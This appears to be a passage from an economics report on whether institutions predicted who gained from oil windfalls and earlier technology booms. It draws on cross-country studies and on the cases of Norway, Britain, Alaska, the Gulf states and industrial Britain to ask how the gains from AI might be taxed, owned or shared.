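Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on growth in 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They rated institutions from 0 to 1 by averaging scores for the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk of expropriation and the risk that the government breaks its contracts. Their regression includes an interaction term, the resource share multiplied by the institutional rating, which lets the effect of resources depend on institutions. After allowing for starting income, openness to trade and investment, they estimated

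effect of resources on yearly growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional rating

The effect is in percentage points of annual growth, for a resource share that runs from 0 to 1. For Nigeria, with a rating of 0.31, an extra 10 percentage points of resource exports would lower growth by 0.96 percentage points a year. After 25 years, the country would be about a fifth poorer than otherwise. The negative effect falls to zero at a rating of 0.93 (14.34 ÷ 15.40), which 15 of the 87 countries reached, all of them rich democracies.

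The table applies the formula to six countries from the published data.

| Country | Institutional rating | Resource exports in 1970, % of GNP | Effect of 10 more points of resources on yearly growth | Actual yearly growth, 1965–1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.31 | 14 | −0.96 | 1.89% |
| Indonesia | 0.37 | 11 | −0.86 | 4.74% |
| Venezuela | 0.56 | 24 | −0.57 | −0.84% |
| Malaysia | 0.69 | 37 | −0.37 | 4.49% |
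| Botswana | 0.70 | 5 | −0.36 | 5.71% |
| Norway | 0.96 | 10 | +0.04 | 3.05% |

Indonesia and Malaysia grew quickly with ratings far below 0.93. In the regression, open trade and high investment explain some of this growth. Mehlum and colleagues also cite Botswana, a favourite example of the benefits of good institutions, where diamonds came to supply 40% of GDP. But the regression uses exports from 1970, before Botswana's first big diamond mine opened, so it counts the country as having few resources.

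The 0.93 threshold also depends heavily on how resources are defined. When Mehlum and colleagues counted only minerals, which are easier to loot than farmland, their coefficients implied a threshold of 0.60, which 33 countries passed. Controls for schooling and ethnic divisions made little difference. But when they excluded the African countries, the interaction coefficient fell from 15.40 to 11.01 and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

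A forecaster would also have needed the ratings in advance. A second version of the test covers growth from 1970 to 1990 but uses a rule-of-law score from 1982. By then, an oil boom that had gone badly might already have lowered a country's score.

Venezuela shows how much the date of an institutional ranking can matter. It became a democracy in 1958 and later took in exiles from dictatorships elsewhere in Latin America. Some early studies of the resource curse counted it as a success, according to *How Institutions Affect Development in Resource-Based Economies* (Chirkova, 2017). Someone ranking oil producers by their institutions in the mid-1970s could easily have put Venezuela near the top, but its income per person peaked in 1977 and had not recovered four decades later.

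### Oil money in tax havens

Growth figures don't show who took the money. In *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth*, Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues (2017) looked for it in foreign bank accounts. They obtained restricted data from the Bank for International Settlements on the deposits that each country's residents held in 17 havens, such as Switzerland, the Cayman Islands and Singapore. The data cover every quarter from 1977 to 2010, a period in which total deposits grew from about $12 billion to $2.6 trillion.

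A ruler can decide how much oil to pump but has little control over the world price. Andersen and colleagues therefore studied how deposits changed when the price moved. They compared petroleum-rich countries, where rents averaged more than 5% of GDP, with petroleum-poor countries under the same kind of regime. They counted a country as an autocracy if it scored −5 or lower on the Polity index, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic).

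When the oil price doubled, deposits in tax havens from petroleum-rich autocracies rose by 22%, or almost 1.5% of GDP. The same price rise added about 10% to a petroleum-rich country's GDP, so roughly 15% of the windfall went into hidden accounts. In all other countries, the estimated rise in deposits was about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero.

The timing of deposits suggests that much of this money belonged to political elites, although ordinary companies and families use havens too. Deposits from autocracies began to rise a few quarters before elections, when rulers risked losing power, and they rose more in oil-rich autocracies. Haven deposits also responded more to oil prices than deposits in other foreign banks did. The true figure may be higher than 15%, because bank deposits make up only about a quarter of the wealth in havens and the main estimate leaves out accounts held through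 shell companies in other havens.

The result for democracies is weaker than it sounds. The comparison group includes every country that scored above −5, so it mixes full democracies with fairly authoritarian governments. Nearly all of the effect came from the worst autocracies, and better institutions made no measurable difference above that level. When Andersen and colleagues measured oil wealth on a continuous scale instead of splitting countries at 5% of GDP, the gap between autocracies and the rest was no longer statistically significant.

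The other 85% did not necessarily reach the public, because a ruler can also spend oil money at home on palaces, an army or jobs for supporters.

### Brazil's coastal municipalities

Comparing places within one country removes many national differences. Brazilian law gives coastal municipalities a share of offshore oil royalties, partly according to how much of each oilfield lies off their coast, which mayors cannot change. The rigs are far out at sea and are supplied from a few large ports, so in most municipalities the oil affects local life only through the public budget.

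Caselli and Michaels, in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, compared 31 coastal Brazilian districts that had offshore oil with 156 that had none. In 1970, before nearly all of the offshore discoveries, the two groups had similar schooling, literacy and housing once geography was taken into account. By 2000, each real of oil output added about 3 centavos to municipal revenue. Of each extra real of revenue, municipalities reported spending 18 centavos on housing and urban development, 14 on education, 13 on transport, 10 on health and 5 on transfers to households.

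Residents saw little of it. Housing, public services, roads and welfare payments improved much less than the reported spending implied, and in some cases not at all. Household income hardly rose. Oil had no significant effect on population, so newcomers had not diluted the benefits. Caselli and Michaels call the gap "missing money" and think the natural explanation is embezzlement. In a 2009 version of the paper, they used media and federal police reports to show that very large oil output led to more allegations of illegal activity involving mayors. The estimates rely heavily on a few places, though, and become very imprecise without the two districts that produced the most oil per person.

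Brazil was a democracy at the time, so elections were not enough to get the money to residents. Baragwanath Vogel's model in *The Effect of Oil Windfalls on Corruption* (2020) may explain why. In it, royalties encourage corrupt people to run for office and make it harder for voters to tell which politicians are honest. If that is right, a windfall can change the quality of a government after a forecaster has measured it. But Brazilian municipalities don't waste every windfall. A study by Stephan Litschig, cited by Caselli and Michaels, found that extra federal transfers raised both education spending and schooling.

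The municipalities also differed in how much tax they collected before the money came. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, measured tax collection in 939 municipalities in 2000 as a share of local GDP, then followed four elections up to 2012. Royalties helped mayors win re-election only where taxes were below about 4% of GDP, as they were in roughly 60% of the municipalities. Where tax collection was one standard deviation below average, a typical increase in royalties raised the chance of re-election by 6.5 percentage points, from an average of about 30%. Royalties had no clear effect where tax collection was one standard deviation above average.

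Mayors in the low-tax municipalities seem to have gained votes by hiring more public employees and spending more on administration. Bhavnani and colleagues' study comes closest to testing a forecast from existing tax institutions, because it measures taxation before most of the money arrived. But it doesn't show that residents of high-tax municipalities got a larger share. The study also found a similar, though less precisely estimated, pattern when it replaced taxes with GDP per person, so the advantage may have come from prosperity rather than taxation.

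### The case against a general curse

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) challenged the idea that oil generally harms democracy. Leaders partly choose how much oil to produce, and older conditions, such as a colonial legacy, can leave a country with both a dictatorship and little to export except oil. Comparing such a country with Canada would make oil look harmful even if it had no effect. Haber and Menaldo instead compared countries with their own past to see whether they became less democratic as their resource income grew, and found no general harm. Brückner and colleagues cite their work as evidence that resources do not usually damage institutions.

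This counts against a simple version of the break view, in which any government that doesn't need to tax its people soon stops answering to them. It is weaker evidence about countries that were never democratic, since they had little democracy to lose. Other political scientists have replied that the harm appears only after about 1980, or only in the Middle East. The 1980 date is plausible because foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments took over their oil industries, mostly in the 1970s, and a long historical average could hide an effect that began then. The evidence on countries that were already democratic is even more mixed. Bhavnani and colleagues list studies in which oil made democracy more stable, had no effect, or encouraged corruption.

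Later work also casts doubt on the original finding that resource-rich countries grew more slowly. Brückner and colleagues point out that some countries may have grown slowly after 1970 because resources had already made them rich. Sachs and Warner also measured resources relative to the size of the economy, so a country could look rich in resources just because it produced little else. When resources are measured per person instead, the relationship becomes positive. In 2020, a country with twice another's resource income per person had a GDP per person about 7% higher, other things equal. Resource-rich countries also had less poverty and showed no sign of having grown more slowly over the 50 years from 1970.

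These figures probably overstate the benefit of resources somewhat. Rich countries can afford more exploration and better drilling, so wealth also leads to more resource income. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that oil usually makes a country poor.

Inequality is more relevant to who gains, but far fewer studies examine it. Brückner and colleagues found no significant effect of resources on the Gini coefficient, even among countries with extensive state ownership and good governance. According to *Brazil's Oil Boom and its Effects on Local Economies*, Guy Michaels's study of American counties found that oil raised education and income per person without worsening inequality. Christopher Hartwell and colleagues (2022) studied discoveries in Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway by comparing each country with a weighted mix of similar countries. They concluded that the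 discoveries either lowered the share of income going to the top or left it unchanged.

Hartwell and colleagues credit strong institutions, but all three of their countries had them, so the study has no weak-institution case for comparison. An unchanged Gini is also a modest achievement. The Gini stays the same if everyone's income rises by 10%, even though someone on $500,000 then gains ten times as much as someone on $50,000.

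### Norway and Congo

Many accounts of the resource curse contrast a success such as Norway with a failure such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, formerly Zaire. On the ratings of institutional quality that Mehlum and colleagues used, Norway scores 0.96 and Zaire 0.30. But in 1965, before Norway had produced any oil, its output per economically active person was nearly 11 times Zaire's. Norway also had nearly universal literacy and a long-established state, while Zaire had been independent for five years and had already been through a civil war. Any of these differences could explain why Norway did better with its resources.

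Statisticians call this confounding. A regression can hold a few of the differences constant, but not all of them when there are only 42 resource-rich countries and the differences tend to occur together. Among these countries, the correlation between institutional rating and 1965 income is about 0.6. Mehlum and colleagues cite later work that tried to isolate the effect of institutions by using historical predictors of them, including the death rates of early European settlers. Using settler death rates shrank the sample, and some estimates lost statistical significance.

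Governments have copied petroleum funds from one another, which provides a rough test of whether a fund's rules work in a new country. The rules were evidently not enough where little else constrained the government. *Should Developing Countries Establish Petroleum Funds?* (Torvik 2018) describes how Chad set up a savings fund for future generations under an agreement with the World Bank. When political tensions grew, the president took the money for the military. Nigeria's stabilisation fund held billions of dollars in 2008 and was empty by 2011, with most of the withdrawals unexplained.

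Strong institutions didn't guarantee success either. Alberta, in Canada, set up its fund in 1976, the same year as Alaska. Torvik reports that Alberta's politicians interfered in its investments, spent too much and saved less than they had planned, while Alaska and Norway kept politicians at a distance from managing their funds. All three places would have scored high on any general rating of institutions, so details such as who could withdraw the money were a better predictor of how well the funds did.

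### Honest governments and generous ones

The cross-country studies mostly measure democracy, corruption and the security of property. None tests whether a country with high taxes and generous benefits shares a windfall more widely than one without them. On the ratings used by Mehlum and colleagues, the United States scores 0.98, slightly above Norway's 0.96. If those ratings predicted how widely a country shares a windfall, the two should share one about equally widely, despite their very different tax and benefit systems.

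A government can also be corrupt and still share its windfall. Chirkova cites research which found that high oil prices in the mid-2000s led to higher public-sector pay in Algeria, Azerbaijan, Iraq, Nigeria, Venezuela and other producers. Few people would call these countries well governed, but a lot of oil money reached public employees. Governments often make such payments to buy support, so the money may go to people useful to the rulers and stop when the oil price falls. The payments still share the windfall, though, and a corruption index would not predict them.

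Countries with honest courts and secure property usually avoided the worst outcomes of oil and mineral windfalls, such as looting by rulers, and the research gives some reason to expect the same with AI. It gives much less reason to think that Norway would share the gains from AI more widely than the United States, or South Korea more widely than either.

### How much institutions explained

Without the interaction between resources and institutions, Mehlum and colleagues' regression accounts for about 69% of the differences in growth across all 87 countries, as measured by adjusted R². Adding the interaction raises this to about 71%. That small increase probably understates the role of institutions, because the regression also includes investment and openness to trade, which good institutions may encourage.

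The hidden-wealth regressions account for only 2 to 4% of the variation in quarterly changes in haven deposits. This is unsurprising because quarterly banking data are noisy, but knowing the regime and the oil price would do little to predict any one country's deposits. In Brazil, adding the interaction between royalties and earlier tax collection raised the adjusted R² for mayors' re-election from 0.19 to 0.20.

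None of these studies measures how much earlier taxes and benefits explain who received a windfall. The best available substitute is growth in the 42 resource-rich countries. A simple calculation from the published data shows that institutional ratings alone account for about 16% of the differences in growth among them, or about 22% together with starting income. Even these figures overstate how well the ratings could have predicted growth, because some of the ratings were not available beforehand. At 16%, the better-rated of two randomly chosen resource-rich countries would have grown faster about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

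## Did sharing institutions come before the windfall, or did the windfall create them?

Norway began producing oil in 1971 but put nothing into its oil fund, the world's best-known institution for sharing a windfall, until 1996. Other institutions existed before production began, including the law that gave the state the seabed. The histories of Norway, Britain, Alaska and the Gulf monarchies show which older institutions would have helped a forecaster.

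### Norway and Britain

Norway and Britain divided most of the North Sea between them in 1965. Both were rich democracies with capable civil services, and both had claimed the seabed for the state before anyone found oil there. Norway had already bargained with private companies over natural resources. From 1909 it let them build large hydroelectric plants only if they agreed to hand the plants over to the state, without payment, after 60 to 80 years. Britain had more experience of state ownership, since it had nationalised its coal mines and had held a large stake in BP since 1914. In Lindert's figures, Britain also spent more on social programmes in 1960 (10.2% of GDP against Norway's 7.9%), although Norway had overtaken it by 1970.

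A forecaster in 1965 would have expected Norway and Britain to do about equally well, and at first they made similar choices. Each founded a state oil company in the 1970s, Statoil and the British National Oil Corporation. The British company held 51% stakes in oil projects, according to the economic historian Martin Chick, and Parliament added a special tax on oil profits in 1975. Norway kept its stakes, but The National (2025) recounts that in 1982 Thatcher's government split up the British company and began selling its oilfields to private investors.

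The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Did the U.K. Miss Out on £400 Billion Worth of Oil Revenue?* compares the results up to about 2014. The table below adds a row for the government's share of the price.

| | Britain | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas produced, billions of barrels | 42.8 | 40.0 |
| Average price per barrel, 2014 dollars | $47 | $57 |
| Government revenue per barrel, 2014 dollars | $11.0 | $29.8 |
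| Government revenue as a share of the price | 23% | 52% |
| Output from fields of over a billion barrels | 23% | 67% |

Higher taxes account for about half of the gap in revenue per barrel, and income from state ownership accounts for the other half. Britain received only about £1.2 billion from selling its oil companies in the early 1980s. Policy advisers in the Cabinet Office had warned in 1980 that a sale would bring in money immediately but cost the treasury much more later.

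Some of Norway's lead was luck, though. Its production peaked later, when prices were higher, and its larger fields cost less to exploit. Atkinson and Hamilton (2016), in *Asset accounting, fiscal policy and the UK's oil and gas resources*, estimate that British taxes captured 65% of the rent from oil and gas between 1975 and 2010. If Britain had captured all of it, it would have collected about $17 a barrel, still far less than Norway. The two studies measure different things, so the $17 is rough, but it suggests that better policy could not have closed the whole gap. Part of Norway's ownership income was also an ordinary return on money the state had risked. Its direct stakes cost it $21.4 billion more than they brought in between 1985 and 1988.

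Britain spent its oil revenue as it arrived. At its peak in 1984, it made up 9.9% of government revenue and 3.7% of GDP. It paid for public services and benefits, and probably kept other taxes lower, but mostly for people who lived in Britain in the 1980s. A column in The Irish Times (2026) is therefore too harsh when it says Britain has "nothing to show" for its oil. Nobody knows exactly who gained, because that depends on what the government would have taxed or cut without the oil.

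Atkinson and Hamilton simulated a British fund that saved all oil revenue from 1975 and paid 3.9% of its value into the budget each year. It would have left the budget with £10–20 billion less each year from 1979 to 1987, in 2010 prices. From 1988 it would have paid out more than it took in from oil. By 2010 it would have held £280 billion, or only about £4,500 per resident. Norway's fund then held roughly 15 times as much per resident, mainly because Norway has so few people.

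Norway spent its early oil revenue too. Parliament created its oil fund in 1990, but for several years the government used all the oil money to cover its budget deficit, according to the Centre for Public Impact. The first deposit, in May 1996, was less than 2 billion kroner. Since 2001 a fiscal rule has limited what governments withdraw from the fund, on average over good and bad years, to its expected return after inflation. Governments estimated that return at 4% of the fund's value until 2017, and have estimated it at 3% since.

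On 30 September 2026 Norway's oil fund held 22,014 billion kroner, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), or about €350,000 for each resident. Most of this came from investment returns. Norwegian Petroleum's *Management of revenues* reports that by the end of 2025 the fund had earned about 2.5 kroner for every krone of oil money that stayed in it. Under the 3% rule, the government can now spend around €10,500 per resident a year. This money goes into the ordinary budget rather than directly to residents, so the welfare state that Norway had already built largely determines who benefits.

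Someone who knew each country's law and civil service in 1965 could have predicted that both treasuries would collect a lot of money, but not that Britain would sell its stakes or that Norway would start saving three decades later.

### Alaska's cheque

Alaska, a thinly populated American state with no tradition of generous welfare, seemed an unlikely place for a universal cash payment. Its most unusual feature was state ownership of its oil land. When Alaska became a state in 1959, the federal government let it choose 104 million acres of public land, and in 1968 oil companies found North America's largest oilfield on land the state had chosen. In most other American oil states, private landowners hold many of the mineral rights and collect the royalties.

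Alaska's legislators quickly spent an early windfall of nearly $900 million (Jones and Marinescu, 2022, *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*). That worried voters, who in 1976 approved a permanent fund by about two to one. The constitutional amendment reserved at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties for the fund but did not mention a dividend. The legislature added one in 1980, partly because yearly payments would give residents a reason to protect the fund (Berman, 2018, *Resource rents, universal basic income, and poverty among Alaska's Indigenous peoples*).

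In the first version of the dividend, set out in the 1980 law at issue in the Supreme Court of Alaska's *Williams v. Zobel* (1980), the payment depended on how many years a person had lived in Alaska since 1959. An adult who had been there since statehood would have received $1,050, and one who had lived there for a year would have received $50. The United States Supreme Court struck this down in 1982 because it discriminated against newcomers. Alaska therefore began paying everyone the same amount, which is the feature that the dividend's admirers abroad most want to copy.

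Alaska also abolished its income tax, which had a top rate of 14.5%, in 1980. It is still the only state to have repealed one, according to the Tax Foundation. The state therefore shared its windfall through both a tax cut that helped high earners most and a dividend that paid residents the same amount regardless of income.

The yearly dividend was as low as $331 in 1984 but has usually exceeded $1,000 since 1996. Someone who received every payment would have collected about $54,000 over 43 years. Berman (2024), in *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, estimates that the dividend reduced the number of Alaskans in poverty by 20–40%. Among rural Indigenous Alaskans, it cut the poverty rate from 28% to less than 22%. The Gini coefficient fell by only 0.02, because an equal payment of this size helps poor families a great deal but barely changes the gap between middle and top incomes. The effect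 on poverty has weakened since 2000 because dividends have not kept up with inflation.

Jones and Marinescu found that the money had no effect on employment, which economists had worried it would reduce, but that the share of Alaskans working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had matched it closely before the payments began. The researchers think some people worked less while the extra spending created jobs in shops and local services, though their evidence for this is only suggestive. The average family received about $3,900 a year, too little to live on, so the result is little guide to the effect of a payment large enough to replace a wage.

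Since 2016, Alaska's politicians have paid residents much less than the dividend formula would give. That year the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money. In 2017 residents received $1,100 instead of more than $2,300 (Alaska Public Media, *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half*, 2017). In 2025 they received $1,000 instead of about $3,800 (Bohrer, *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund*, 2025).

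These cuts fit poorly with Pierson's theory that programmes survive because recipients notice losses and taxpayers barely notice savings. Almost everyone in Alaska receives the dividend in one visible payment a year, yet legislators cut it by nearly three-quarters. Restoring an income tax would also have caused visible losses, and without one the state had few other ways to balance its budget as oil revenue fell. The fund survived intact because the constitution protects its principal, while the dividend was protected only by an ordinary law.

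The choice also affected who paid. Cutting everyone's dividend by $2,800 costs a family of four $11,200 whether its income is $40,000 or $400,000. An income tax that raised the same amount would have taken far more from the richer family.

Johnston (2026), in *Fiscal Policy*, reports on a forum where Alaskan politicians debated what to do next. State representative Carolyn Hall wanted to pause the dividend because paying it in full would leave nothing for most state departments. Representative Will Stapp defended it as a limit on government, since legislators have to justify each programme against money that voters would otherwise receive.

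Angela Rodell, who used to run the fund, told the same forum that Texas, New Mexico and Wyoming also have large public funds that draw on mineral wealth. None pays residents a cheque. Texas spends the money on schools and Wyoming on general services. A forecaster who knew in 1959 that Alaska would own its oil could have predicted a rich state government, but comparing Alaska with these states, which have similar politics and laws, would have suggested that it would not pay a dividend.

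### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies had even less of a welfare state before oil. Kuwait's economy depended on trade and pearl diving until the pearl market collapsed around 1930. Abu Dhabi had hardly any modern schools or hospitals in 1960, two years before its first oil exports. The Gulf rulers had few officials and collected little tax beyond customs duties, but they controlled the rights to the oil. They leased these rights to foreign companies and, in most cases, took them back in the 1970s.

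They used the money to build some of the world's most generous support for citizens, including free health care and education, subsidised electricity, cheap housing loans and, above all, secure government jobs. Kuwait started investing its surplus abroad in 1953. Torvik counts this as the first petroleum fund, 43 years before Norway's first deposit.

The governments could do this without sophisticated administration because handing out jobs and cheap power is easier than assessing incomes. The amount of oil per citizen also mattered. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), the political scientist Michael Herb distinguishes Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates, which could afford to put most working citizens on the public payroll, from poorer producers such as Bahrain and Oman.

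Social position before oil influenced which citizens did best. Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) argues that Kuwait's merchant families, who had helped finance the rulers before oil, gave up much of their political influence in return for wealth. The state bought land from them at high prices and protected their businesses from foreign competition.

Foreign nationals make up about 70% of the population in Kuwait and nearly 90% in Qatar and the Emirates. Many earn several times what they could at home, so they also gain from the oil economy, but they gain through their jobs, which traditionally also gave them the right to stay. If citizens are a tenth of the population, benefits worth $30,000 per citizen come to only $3,000 per resident when foreigners are counted.

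Kuwait's nationality law of 1959 recognised as original citizens those whose families had settled there before 1920. The Emirati law of 1972 set the cutoff at 1925 for Arab residents. Both cutoffs fell before oil exports began, but the laws were passed afterwards, so nobody could have consulted them in 1940. Someone in 1972, just before the price of oil quadrupled, could have used them to predict who would share the larger windfall. A forecast based on existing benefits would have missed how generous the states became, and one based on their administrative weakness would have been too pessimistic about how citizens would fare.

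### What the forecaster should have looked at

Existing benefits poorly predicted whether governments would share or save a windfall. Alaska and the Gulf states had few benefits beforehand but made large transfers, while Britain had an established welfare state and saved none of its windfall. Norway is the best evidence that benefits are a useful predictor, because its fund now pays for services that existed before the fund did. Even in Norway, though, they predicted how the money would be spent better than whether any would be left.

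Ownership of the subsoil did more to determine whether the public got anything. It can't explain the differences between these four histories, since a government controlled the oil in all of them, but it does distinguish them from places like Pennsylvania. Private landowners there receive most of the royalties from natural gas, so the windfall goes mostly to people who own farms.

Membership rules predicted who would receive the money. The Gulf states had explicit rules, and Alaska tried to favour long-standing residents over newer ones until the Supreme Court stopped it. A similar rule applied to Indigenous Alaskans. In 1971 Congress settled their land claims by giving mineral rights to 12 regional corporations, whose shares went to people enrolled then. Those born later had to inherit shares or receive them as gifts, unless their corporation voted to issue new ones. In 2015 a typical holding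 of 100 shares paid $6,000 in the Arctic Slope corporation and $260 in Sealaska, because some regions had far more valuable resources than others.

Administrative capacity helped in a narrower way. Norway and Britain needed skilled officials to tax dozens of oil fields with different costs, while Gulf rulers could collect a large share from a few companies, which they later owned. Good administration is therefore a better predictor of whether a government can tax a complicated industry, as AI seems likely to be, than of whether it will share the proceeds.

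### Oil and AI as things to tax or own

Norway taxes oil profits at 78%, and companies still bid for licences because they can't drill for Norwegian oil anywhere else. Lund quotes the International Monetary Fund's view that the tax is perhaps the closest any country has come to a pure tax on rent. A profitable field stays profitable after the tax, because if it earns $10 billion more than the company needed to go ahead, the company still keeps $2.2 billion of that.

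An AI developer can more easily move its profits and its next data centre abroad. Governments can charge for the things it needs that are harder to move, such as a grid connection, a building permit or access to local customers. But no single country controls enough of these to charge close to 78%, except possibly those with the largest markets.

Norway also owned its seabed before anyone knew what was under it. Companies accepted the state's terms when they applied for a licence, so the state didn't have to take oilfields from existing owners. AI companies already have owners, and their share prices include the profits that investors expect. A government that bought a tenth of a company worth $1.75 trillion would pay $175 billion, and would gain only if the company did better than its share price implied. To gain as Norway did, it would have to obtain the shares for less than they are worth,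 which means taxing or taking something that people already have.

Public ownership of the oil also gives governments a simple argument for sharing the proceeds. Stapp told the Alaskan forum that most residents regard the dividend as their personal share of minerals they own together. Yelizarova's case for a global AI dividend has a similar moral basis, but the public doesn't legally own AI.

Competition can erode the rent from AI more easily than the rent from oil. Oil has a world price, so a field that can produce at $20 a barrel earns a rent of $40 on each barrel when the price is $60. Other companies can't copy the field, but they can train a rival AI model, which would leave less rent to tax. If one developer gained a lead that nobody could match, its rent might last as long as an oilfield's and be much larger.

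Oil production currently depends less on skilled people than AI development does. Fewer than one in 200 Alaskan wage earners works directly in oil and gas, yet the Tax Foundation estimates that the industry typically produces about 22% of the state's output. If its engineers left, the oil would still be there for their replacements to extract. When AI researchers leave a developer, they can take much of what makes it valuable with them, and a government that taxed AI harshly might lose them to another country. This difference should shrink if AI systems take over more of the research, because more of the value would then be in chips, buildings and power supplies, which are at least easier for a government to find.

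Oil also runs out. Torvik points out that oil revenue is the sale of an asset rather than income, so a country that spends it all becomes poorer in the long run. This is why Norway saves the oil money and spends only the return. Profits from AI could continue for as long as people use it, in which case a government could spend its share each year without taking anything from later generations. Copying Norway's 3% rule would then withhold money from people who have just lost their wages. The rule would make more sense if the profits turned out to be temporary.

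### Is an oil fund a good model for AI?

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders cited Norway and Alaska in support of a bill that would give an American public fund a half stake in the largest AI companies. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a post on the blog Slightly Wonky, Cameron (2026) replies that AI companies are nothing like the industries behind those funds. Technology companies reinvest their profits and pay shareholders very little cash, so the promised payout of 5% a year is about ten times what such shares normally yield. The fund would have to sell shares to pay it, and each sale would leave it with fewer votes to control the companies. Forcing the companies to pay out more would slow the growth that made their shares attractive.

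Cameron adds that public finances would depend on a handful of risky firms. The firms would probably also lose value as soon as the government took half of them with the stated aim of slowing them down.

The best answer to the point about cash is that Norway's fund doesn't rely on dividends alone. If a stake grows by 8% a year and the fund sells 3% of its shares annually, the remaining stake is still worth nearly 5% more than it was a year earlier. Selling shares does reduce the fund's control, but slowly. A fund that started with half of a company and sold 3% of its remaining shares every year would still own 37% after ten years, or 30% if it sold 5% a year. Congress could also regulate AI through ordinary law and use the shares only for income.

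Norway also reduced the concentration of risk by turning its oil money into stakes in around 7,200 companies, so the fund no longer depends on oil. An AI fund could likewise sell some of its AI shares and buy shares in other companies, but it would then gain less if AI companies ended up with most of the world's profits. Even a diversified fund can have large swings in value. In the third quarter of 2026, Norway's fund fell by 670 billion kroner, about as much as the government can spend from it in a year under the 3% rule.

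None of this answers Cameron's point about what happens to share prices when a government takes half of a company. Norway's fund is no guide to this, because it manages money that the state already had a right to collect.

The Norwegian model may suit countries without AI companies better than it suits the United States. Such a country can own shares in developers that it can't tax very effectively. It would have to pay for the shares out of taxes or borrowing, and building up a fund would take time. If it saved 1% of GDP a year and the fund's annual return was three percentage points higher than the country's economic growth rate, the fund would be worth about 27% of GDP after 20 years. Under Norway's rule, that would pay for public spending of 0.8% of GDP a year.

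## Who gained from earlier technological booms?

Unlike oil money, the gains from a new technology go first to owners, workers and customers, and the state takes its share later, mostly through taxes. If institutions determine who gets these gains, we would expect countries that used the same machines under different rules to have divided the gains differently.

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the boom that writers on AI cite most. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared output per worker with real wages, meaning pay adjusted for the cost of living. Output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages then grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% between 1840 and 1900 compared with 90%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845.

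Allen explains both periods by the supply of capital. The new machines made investment more profitable, and the profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved much of this profit and bought more machinery. Once they had accumulated enough, each worker had more equipment, and wages began to rise along with output. Allen's model does not include Parliament or trade unions.

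### How far wages fell behind

Economic historians disagree about whether there was much of a pause in real wage growth. Crafts (2020) sets out the competing estimates in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*.

| Estimate | Growth in Britain or England, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, as corrected by Crafts | 39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
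| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew faster than output during England's Industrial Revolution. Humphries and Weisdorf, in *Unreal wages?*, used the pay of workers hired by the year, because nobody knows how many days a year day labourers worked. Allen rejects Clark's figures, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of these two optimistic series.

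Crafts nevertheless concludes that labour's share of national income hardly changed, because Allen's calculation used the wrong prices. Workers compare their pay with the price of what they buy, which was mostly food. An employer compares it with the price of what the firm sells, and this second comparison determines labour's share:

labour share = (w ÷ p) ÷ (Y ÷ L)

Here w is the average money wage, p is the average price of everything the country produces, Y is real output and L is the number of workers. Crafts puts workers' share of income at 55.8% in 1800. By 1840, w ÷ p had risen by 34% and output per worker by 26%, which raised the share to 59.2%. If wages are divided by the cost of living instead of p, they rise by only 16%, and the share falls to about 51%. Allen had to use the cost of living because nobody had yet published a good yearly series for p.

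The difference between the two price indexes also shows that foreign customers gained. Cotton cloth became cheaper much faster than bread did, and Britain exported a lot of cloth. Between 1801 and 1840 the price of British exports fell by 44% relative to the price of imports, so foreign customers received a good part of the gain from British mills. War and tariffs on imported grain kept food expensive at home. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) therefore blames politicians rather than machines for the hardship. If that is right, institutions mattered a great deal, since a Parliament full of landowners had passed the grain tariffs. Even so, landowners' share of national income fell from 21.8% in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860, while the share going to profits rose from 17.2% to 31.3%.

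None of these figures is very reliable. Clark's collection of English wages is the largest, but Paker, Stephenson and Wallis (2025), in *Predictive Modeling the Past*, count an average of only 13 observations of labourers' pay a year over the seven centuries it covers. When they estimated wages from the same data with a different statistical method, their results differed from the standard Bank of England series by more than 10% in some decades.

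Averages also hide what happened to particular workers. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes the cotton weavers who worked at home on handlooms. Machine spinning made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, which gave these weavers plenty of work and good pay. Factory owners then introduced power looms. A handloom weaver's weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while factory workers' pay stayed at about 120. Average pay in the cotton industry fell by almost half, even though cotton was Britain's main growth industry.

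Power looms probably caused less of this early fall than the story suggests. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 of them and 240,000 handloom weavers, some 56,000 more weavers than in 1806. Weaving was easy to learn, so the trade was already crowded when the machines arrived. Power looms did eventually replace most handloom weavers, leaving only 43,000 by 1850.

### Votes, unions and the demand for workers

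Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers share in growth only if new technology creates tasks for people as well as removing them, and if workers have enough power to claim part of the proceeds. Early industrial Britain met neither condition. Fewer than one in ten men could vote before 1832, and the law banned unions for much of the period. After about 1850, railways and heavy industry created new kinds of design, repair and clerical work. Parliament also extended the vote and gave unions legal protection, and pay rose with profits.

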